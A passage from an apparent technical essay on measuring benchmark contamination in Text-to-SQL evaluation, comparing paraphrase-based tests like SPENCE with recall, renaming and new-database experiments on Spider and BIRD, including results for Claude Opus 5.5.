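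If a paraphrase changes a question's meaning, a correct answer to it will be marked wrong. Annotators compared 300 Spider paraphrases, 100 each from ranks 1, 5 and 10, with their originals and judged more than 85% equivalent, so up to 15% were not fully equivalent. If a model gets 77% of the originals right and is marked wrong whenever the meaning has changed, its accuracy would fall by up to 11.6 points, about as much as the drops at the most distant ranks.

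Faulty paraphrases can't explain the slope if their share is the same at every rank, and the annotators found no systematic change. But with 100 paraphrases per rank, a difference in that share of about nine points between ranks 1 and 10 would be within the margin of error. Such a difference would lower accuracy by about seven points.

The singer example includes a faulty paraphrase. At rank 8, GPT-5 changed a request for a list of the singers' countries into a question about how many there are. The tested model correctly wrote a query that counts them, but *SPENCE* lists this as a failure. Rewording a Text-to-SQL question often changes its meaning in small ways like this. When Chang and colleagues had crowd workers reword 100 Spider questions five times each, only 270 of the 500 results still matched the gold query. GPT-5's task was easier, because those workers had not seen the schema or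 the SQL.

The same prompt had already produced similar drops that nobody attributed to contamination. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), three of the five people behind SPENCE, reworded 1,000 Spider questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 405B lost 10.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.4. They concluded that models are brittle when the wording changes. Larger models generally memorise more, so memorisation alone would not explain why the smallest Llama lost the most. However, each model answered paraphrases it had written itself, and the 8B model may have written worse ones.

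They also found that Llama 3.3 70B lost 27.9 points on Spider queries that sort their results and 5.2 points on the rest. This may be because paraphrases often blur or omit the required order. Memorisation could explain the gap only if the model had memorised the sorting queries much better than the others.

SPENCE argues that general brittleness should also lower scores on BIRD, whose databases and queries are more complex. But GPT-5 wrote SPENCE's paraphrases from the gold queries, which could raise scores on BIRD. Jin and Zhu's audit showed that many of BIRD's gold queries don't do what the question asks. A paraphrase written from such a query describes what the query actually does, so a model that understands the paraphrase is marked correct.

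One BIRD question, for example, asks for the number of active and closed District Community Day Schools in Alpine County. All ten of its printed paraphrases ask about schools in general, presumably because the gold query doesn't filter by school type. Safarzadeh and colleagues expected unclear questions to gain most from this kind of rewording. On BIRD, the gain from clearer questions could cancel the loss from unfamiliar wording, so the curve could be flat whether or not models had memorised the benchmark.

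All six models have training cutoffs after BIRD's release in May 2023, so they may have seen it too. The four benchmarks also provide limited evidence about age because SParC and CoSQL use Spider's databases, which makes the comparison closer to one family of benchmarks against BIRD. The team concedes that older benchmarks may also differ in difficulty and question style, and that the link with age is only a correlation.

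The shape of the curves is another reason for doubt. According to SPENCE, accuracy on a contaminated benchmark is unusually stable under small changes, then falls sharply under larger ones. SParC and CoSQL fit that description better than Spider, which is supposed to be the most contaminated but where accuracy drops at rank 1.

Some recent models are sensitive to changes unrelated to familiar wording. *SQLStructEval* (2026) sampled several queries for each of 200 Spider questions and recorded each model's most common SQL structure. Rewording the question changed that structure for 180 questions with GPT-5 mini and 39 with Gemini 3 Pro. Reordering the tables or columns, with the question kept the same, changed it for 128 and 13 questions, respectively. Different structures can return the same result, so these counts don't directly measure accuracy.

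Rewording a matched dataset as well would separate general brittleness from memory of Spider's questions. With invented scores:

| | Original wording | Reworded | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 78% | 66% | 12 points |
| Termite | 68% | 60% | 8 points |

If Termite hasn't leaked, a model can't have memorised its questions, so the eight-point fall there shows how much rewording lowers the score without memorisation. Only the remaining four points of the fall on Spider would suggest that the model has memorised Spider's questions. For the comparison to be valid, the same paraphraser would have to reword both datasets in the same language, and people would have to check each paraphrase against its gold query.

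### Contamination that survives rewording

A model can also memorise a question in a form that works for many wordings. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained models on reworded copies of test questions and then tested them on the originals:

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
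| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |

Even training on a Chinese translation of MMLU's questions and answer options raised the 13B model to 80.9% on the English original. If memorisation carries over this well, a contaminated model's score would fall only slightly in a test like SPENCE, so rewording can detect only what ConStat calls syntax-specific contamination. The problem is worse with Spider because most of its gold queries are paired with two wordings of the question, so a model trained on the whole file has already seen paraphrases.

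More recent work suggests the benefit can extend to questions the model has never seen in any wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied *semantic duplicates*, training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. In the published training data of the model Olmo 3, they found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

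They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Training | Half with duplicates | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | None | 66.0 overall | 66.0 overall |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR | Newly generated semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP | None | 46.4 overall | 46.4 overall |
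| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, training on the test raised accuracy on both halves of the benchmark by about 20 points, so comparing the halves would reveal almost nothing about contamination. A matched dataset that closely imitates a benchmark could miss contamination in the same way. On MBPP, the gap between the halves was 14 points after training on exact copies, but less than two after training on semantic duplicates. Olmo 3's accuracy on a separate detective-story benchmark did not rise after the MuSR training, which suggests that the model had learned something narrow. But its accuracy there was close to chance, so that benchmark might not have detected a broader improvement.

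### A comparison of 20 updating strategies

Rewording is one of many ways to update a benchmark without redoing it from scratch. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 20 such methods on five benchmarks, none of them for Text-to-SQL. They chose ten models that showed no contamination under three detection methods, and tested them before and after training them on the original questions. Mild training mixed the benchmark with 20,000 other examples and made one pass over the data. Intensive training used only the benchmark and made three passes.

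They scored each strategy on two measures:

```
fidelity   = share of questions with the same result (right or wrong)
             on the original and updated versions, before contamination

resistance = share of updated questions with the same result
             before and after the model trains on the originals
```

Leaving a benchmark unchanged gives a fidelity of 1 but offers no protection. These are the averages for MMLU:

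| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| New sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.858 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that require analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Changing the sentence structure, the strategy closest to SPENCE, gave almost no protection on MMLU. It did somewhat better on RepliQA, a benchmark about invented documents, where resistance under mild contamination rose from 0.709 to 0.776. None of the 16 meaning-preserving strategies significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks. Newly generated questions were much more resistant on the two benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tested them, but had low fidelity.

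Low fidelity matters less for measuring memorisation than for replacing a benchmark. A matched dataset needs the same average difficulty as the original, and a model can get a question right but an equally hard reworded version wrong. But low fidelity can also mean that the difficulty has changed. In one example, a question about the products of a single chemical reaction became a request to compare that reaction with others of its kind. Generated questions therefore need the same difficulty checks as hand-written ones.

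## Recall and accuracy on unseen databases in a 2026 model

A model can memorise a benchmark without showing an accuracy gap if it is strong enough to answer the questions anyway. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues looked separately at memory and its effect on accuracy. They tested Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) released in September and trained partly on publicly available online data that could easily include Spider and BIRD.

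The team wanted to use Opus as the slower agent behind their own small Text-to-SQL system and needed to know how far to trust its benchmark scores. As an agent, Opus could print a database's schema with three sample rows per table, and its instructions allowed up to eight SQL queries before a final answer. It worked in a sandbox without the gold queries, and the team scanned its transcripts for attempts to look elsewhere. All scores measure execution accuracy on a single database.

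### Writing queries without the schema

To test recall, the team gave Opus only a question and the database's name and asked it to write a query. For the concert_singer database, for example, it would have to answer "Show the stadium names without any concert" without being told that a stadium table exists or that Stadium_ID links it to the concert table. A query counted as verbatim if it matched the gold query apart from spacing, capital letters and quotation marks.

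The team used four public sets of questions. Spider-Realistic consists of 508 Spider questions with most column names removed. The test split of KaggleDBQA, a 2021 benchmark, has 185 questions on eight databases. The other two sets come from BIRD. One has 348 questions from its training split, and the other is Mini-Dev, a selection of 500 questions from its development split.

| | Spider-Realistic | KaggleDBQA | BIRD training sample | BIRD Mini-Dev |
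|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold queries reproduced verbatim, no schema | 92.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy, no schema | 94.7% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy with the database | 92.7% | 76.2% | 80.2% | Not reported |

A model could guess some short queries. For example, `SELECT count(*) FROM singer` is easy to infer from the question "How many singers do we have?" and the database name concert_singer. But a model couldn't plausibly guess 92.3% of the gold queries in Spider-Realistic, where the questions are more complex and usually don't mention the columns. Opus also followed each dataset's own conventions, such as its abbreviations for table names.

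Deng and colleagues reworded Spider's questions to make Spider-Realistic but kept the gold queries, and Opus still returned those queries. Opus may therefore recall memorised queries even when a test rewords the questions. However, Spider-Realistic has been public for years, so Opus may have seen the reworded questions as well.

On the other three sets, Opus reproduced about half of the gold queries and answered at least another 26% to 31% of the questions correctly with different SQL. For those questions, it must have recalled or guessed the table and column names. It could have learned them from the benchmark or from the public databases behind it, as with Spider's network_1. Exposure to the public databases is a weaker explanation for reproducing a long gold query, because someone wrote that query for the benchmark.

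All four sets are public, so the test has no baseline for guessing. Testing Opus on unseen questions in the same way, without a schema, would provide one.

### Completing half a question

The team also cut questions off after half their words and asked Opus to finish them, sometimes naming the dataset and sometimes not. "Show the stadium names" could continue with "without any concert", "and their capacities" or many other endings. The dataset's name may help a model that has memorised the question to retrieve the right ending, but it gives a model that is only guessing at most a hint about style.

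| Exact completions out of 100 | Spider-Realistic | KaggleDBQA | BIRD training sample | BIRD Mini-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset named | 22 | 66 | 77 | 91 |
| Dataset not named | 16 | 4 | 8 | 25 |

Opus had evidently memorised many of BIRD's questions as well as its queries, since a hint about style can't easily explain a rise from 8 to 77 exact completions.

The six-point rise on Spider-Realistic could be due to chance. The team also scored the completions against the real endings with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Naming the dataset raised this score significantly on all four sets. Opus may have finished some Spider-Realistic questions with Spider's original wording, which an exact comparison would count as wrong. That would explain why it completed so few of these questions while reproducing nearly all of their gold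 queries.

### What changes when the database is available

Opus did about as well without the schema as with the whole database. On Spider-Realistic, it got ten more questions right without the schema. The difference could be due to chance or to Spider's faulty gold queries, which a model is more likely to match from memory than by inspecting the tables.

Equal scores could mean that Opus recited answers in both conditions, or that it recited them in one and worked them out in the other. The wording of its queries suggests that it worked out many of its answers. With the database, Opus answered 84.0% of BIRD's 1,534 development questions correctly, but only 20.9% of its queries matched the gold text. Without the schema, it had reproduced 58.4% of the gold queries in Mini-Dev, which is drawn from the same split. If Opus had mostly been reciting, we would expect the two match rates to be similar.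 The comparison isn't exact, because Mini-Dev covers only a third of the split. Opus could also have recalled a query and then rewritten it.

The equality also depends on the interface. In the main runs, Opus worked inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and handled up to 25 questions per session. The team later used the plain programming interface, with a separate conversation for each question and the schema in the first message. On the BIRD training sample, Opus scored 86.5% with the schema in this set-up, seven points more than without it.

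### Renaming every table and column

If Opus depends on remembered names, new names should lower its accuracy. The team tested this on the eight databases of the BIRD training sample, using the renamed copies and reworded questions described earlier. Opus got 129 of 177 questions right (72.88%) on the renamed copies, compared with 128 (72.32%) on the originals.

With 177 questions, this result does not rule out a modest effect. For example, if 20 answers changed between the two versions, the 95% margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

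Opus also had help from the team's small system. The 177 questions were the harder ones, for which that system's confidence was too low for it to answer alone. For each question, Opus received up to eight groups of the system's candidate queries, with previews of their results. The system had generated these queries for the original databases, and the team then translated them into the new names. Because the system's underlying language model had been fine-tuned on all of BIRD's training questions, some translated candidates may still have contained memorised answers.

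In an earlier experiment on other BIRD questions, Opus had candidate queries for 330 questions and chose one of them for 279. If it did the same here, the renaming test was largely a test of choosing queries, like the one Ranaldi and colleagues gave their annotators. The test doesn't show how well Opus would do on renamed databases without candidates.

Even without candidates, renaming leaves a query's structure intact, as with the pottery database. An agent that remembers the stadium query can look up the new names and write the equivalent query about kilns. The database tool makes partial memory more useful because the agent can run a half-remembered query, see the result and correct it. GPT-3.5 could also read the names in its dump, but it couldn't test and correct a query this way. Memon and colleagues accept that their test blocks verbatim recall but not recall of a query's structure.

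*BIRD Obfuscation* (2026) could support a larger test, with 6,743 questions on 57 databases. It translates most databases' table and column names into French, German, Spanish or romanised Mandarin, and leaves about a fifth in English as a control. Any change in accuracy on the English group shows how much scores vary when the names stay the same. In the translated groups, the change of language can also affect accuracy, as it can in Termite, which probably uses Italian.

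The dataset also has versions with decoys, which are subtly wrong copies of columns and tables under plausible alternative names. A model that remembers BIRD's schemas could recognise the real column by its original name, but less easily after the renaming. Decoys should therefore reduce such a model's accuracy more in the renamed databases than in the originals. The dataset's page reports no model scores, so it gives no evidence yet of how much Opus or any other model depends on familiar names.

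### Questions about new databases

The team's other test used databases that Opus could not have memorised. They had Claude agents build eight from public data dated 1 July 2026 or later, apart from small reference tables. The subjects were:

- food and drug enforcement reports
- earthquakes
- weather alerts
- English and Welsh property sales
- the knockout matches of the 2026 World Cup
- crimes in Chicago
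- traffic crashes in Chicago
- Formula 1 races

The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 40 questions per database, each with a hint and a gold query. The query had to run, give the same result every time and return between one and 1,000 rows. Another model, GLM 5.3, judged the items, and the team kept the first 30 for each database. Other AI agents then wrote their own query for each of the 240 questions before judging the gold query. The team removed 13 items that most of these agents called wrong, which left 227. One team member checked 20 by hand and found no mistakes.

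Opus answered 221 of the 227 correctly (97.4%) in Claude Code and 217 (95.6%) through the plain interface.

The questions and gold queries date from October, after the model's release, so Opus can't have recalled them. It may still have learned the usual structure of such data in training. The agencies behind the earthquake and weather data have published similar records for years, and BIRD has its own Formula 1 database. Claude agents also designed the schemas, and may have chosen names that are easy for another Claude model to interpret.

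The checks probably raised Opus's score. If the judging agents and Opus tend to misread the same questions, the agents will have removed some items that had correct gold queries and that Opus would have got wrong. The team didn't record which model did the judging, and says it may have been Claude. Counting all 13 removed items as failures would lower Opus's score to 92.1%. The manual check covered too few questions to rule out that a fair number of gold queries are wrong.

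The 92% result shows that Opus can write correct SQL for databases it has not seen, but not how much memorisation adds to its scores on BIRD.

### An accuracy gap with the wrong sign

If we treated the new set as a matched dataset for the BIRD training sample, the accuracy gap (BIRD minus new set) would be 80.2 − 97.4 = −17.2 points. Memory of BIRD is very unlikely to have made Opus 17 points worse on BIRD, so most of the gap must come from differences between the datasets.

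Memon and colleagues say their new questions are easier than BIRD's because they often include the column names or codes to use. An invented example is "How many alerts have severity 'Extreme'?", which states both the column and the value. BIRD also has many wrong gold queries, as Jin and Zhu's audit showed, whereas the new set went through several checks meant to remove them.

These differences could hide a real advantage from memory. The gap would be −17 points if Opus gained eight points on BIRD from memory and the new set were 25 points easier for it, but also if memory added nothing and the new set were 17 points easier. The size of the gap also changes with the interface, shrinking to −9 points (86.5 − 95.6) through the plain one.

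The scores of the team's small system don't establish that the two sets are equally hard. It got 63.2% on the BIRD sample and 63.9% on the new set, but it can write only queries that fit a fixed grammar, and its underlying model had trained on the BIRD questions. Correcting for difficulty as ConStat does would require a range of models more like Opus.

A model cannot have memorised answers from data produced after its training cutoff, but a dataset meant to measure memorisation would also have to match BIRD's hints, question style, difficulty and schema sizes.

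### Having the answers without depending on them

Some simple arithmetic shows how Opus could remember most of a benchmark and gain little from it. Let *s* be the chance that a model solves a question without memory, and *m* the chance that it remembers a correct answer. If the two are independent and the model succeeds whenever either works, then:

```
score             = s + m(1 - s)
gain from memory  = m(1 - s)
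```

Memory helps only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong.

| Chance of solving without memory | Gain if it remembers 25% | Gain if it remembers 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | 45 points |
| 80% | 5 points | 18 points |
| 95% | 1.3 points | 4.5 points |

A model can have memorised many of the answers and still show only a small accuracy gap. One that has memorised 90% of the answers but could solve 95% of the questions without them gains less from memorisation than one that has memorised 25% and could solve half.

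A database tool raises *s*. Without one, a model has to guess whether a column contains "France" or "French". An agent with the tool can list the values, run a draft query and fix it if it returns nothing. The database supplies many details that a model could otherwise get only from memory.

In practice, memory and skill are probably not independent. If a model mainly remembers short, simple queries, it could have written most of them anyway, so the gain from memory will be smaller than in the table. Wrong gold queries increase the gain, and BIRD has so many that even an excellent SQL writer could benefit from memorising them.

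The same arithmetic shows why GPT-3.5's drop on Termite and Opus's high score on the new databases do not make a trend. GPT-3.5 scored about 11 points lower on Termite than on Spider. A model that solves half the questions would need to remember only about 23% of Spider's answers to produce that gap, far less than Opus seems to remember. The two tests also differ in almost every other respect:

| | GPT-3.5 on Termite | Opus 5.5 on the new databases |
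|---|---|---|
| Questions | 202 on ten databases | 227 on eight databases |
| Question writer | People | An AI model |
| Language | Probably Italian | English |
| Matched to a benchmark | Yes, to Spider | No |
| Access to the database | A dump with sample rows | A tool for running queries |
| Scoring | Test suite accuracy | Execution accuracy |

The scores don't show whether newer models depend less on memory or whether the tool made the difference. Testing this would require running both models on the same matched pair of datasets, with and without the tool. Termite could no longer be used as the unseen dataset for Opus without checking whether it had leaked into the model's training data.

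### The disagreement over BIRD

Opus could write out more than half of Mini-Dev's gold queries from memory. This seems to conflict with *SPENCE*, which found a nearly flat accuracy curve on BIRD and took it as a sign of little contamination.

SPENCE tested six models from 2024 and 2025, while the other study tested Opus 5.5, from September 2026, more than three years after BIRD's release. In that time, people have copied BIRD's questions and queries into many repositories, papers and training sets. OmniSQL-7B, which the *LuthorSQL* system uses, is one of the models fine-tuned on them.

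Results from another study of older models fit this explanation. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, gave seven open-weight models BIRD's development questions with the schema and hints, and counted the queries that matched the gold text:

| Models | Accuracy | Verbatim matches |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B and 13B | 24% to 26% | 2.3% to 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 models from 2024 | 37% to 55% | 4.2% to 5.6% |

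Opus's comparable figure is the 20.9% it reached with the database, not the 58.4% it reached without a schema. Part of the difference comes from skill, because a model that answers more questions correctly will match more gold queries by coincidence. If every verbatim match was also a correct answer, matches made up nearly a tenth of CodeLlama's correct answers and a quarter of Opus's. The share for the 2024 models was probably close to CodeLlama's. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain Opus's higher match rate, although Opus may also be better at imitating the usual style of such queries.

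Beskorovainyi concludes that the low rates are evidence against wholesale memorisation but don't rule out subtler exposure. That caution is sensible, since a model given the schema may remember a gold query and write something else, as Opus apparently often did. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the seven models, was also one of the six in SPENCE's test, where its accuracy on BIRD had the weakest link with paraphrase distance. The two signals are consistent for that model, but nobody has reported whether it can write BIRD's queries without a schema.

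The studies also measured different things. SPENCE tests whether accuracy depends on familiar wording. A model could have memorised BIRD and show no such dependence, either because it can recall answers to reworded questions or because it can solve the questions without recall. A flat curve therefore can't show that BIRD was absent from the training data. At most, it shows that the six models' scores did not depend on BIRD's exact wording, and BIRD's faulty gold queries may also have flattened the curve.

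It would be easy to compare the two tests directly by asking SPENCE's six models for BIRD queries without giving them a schema, and running Opus on SPENCE's paraphrases. High recall together with a flat curve would confirm that the tests detect different things.

### Old answers as a sign of reliance

BIRD's corrections provide a more direct test of whether a model relies on memory. In November 2025, the BIRD team published a revised development set with new gold results for some questions. Where the old result is wrong, a model that relies on memory is more likely to return it than one that works from the database.

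Memon and colleagues found 83 such questions. Opus, which again had candidate queries from the small system, matched the old result on 39 and the new one on 26. The small system matched the old result on 15 and the new one on 24. We would expect this pattern if Opus sometimes relied on memory, but the sample is too small to be sure. If Opus were equally likely to match either result, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 26 would happen about 14% of the time. Both systems had also answered the questions in their original wording, which may sometimes fit the old result better.

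A tester can create more cases of this kind by editing questions so that the answer changes, as Chang and colleagues did with Spider. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the idea to arithmetic problems, because a model that relies on memory should tend to keep giving the old answer.

For concert_singer, the tester could change "Show the stadium names without any concert" to "Show the stadium names with exactly one concert", and count how often the model still returns the stadiums without concerts. This count is less sensitive to difficulty than an accuracy gap is, because a harder question leads to more wrong answers of every kind, not to the old answer in particular. Careless reading can also produce the old answer, so the tester should make the same kinds of edit to questions the model has never seen and compare the two rates. Running the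 test with and without the database tool would show whether access to the data makes the model rely less on its memory.
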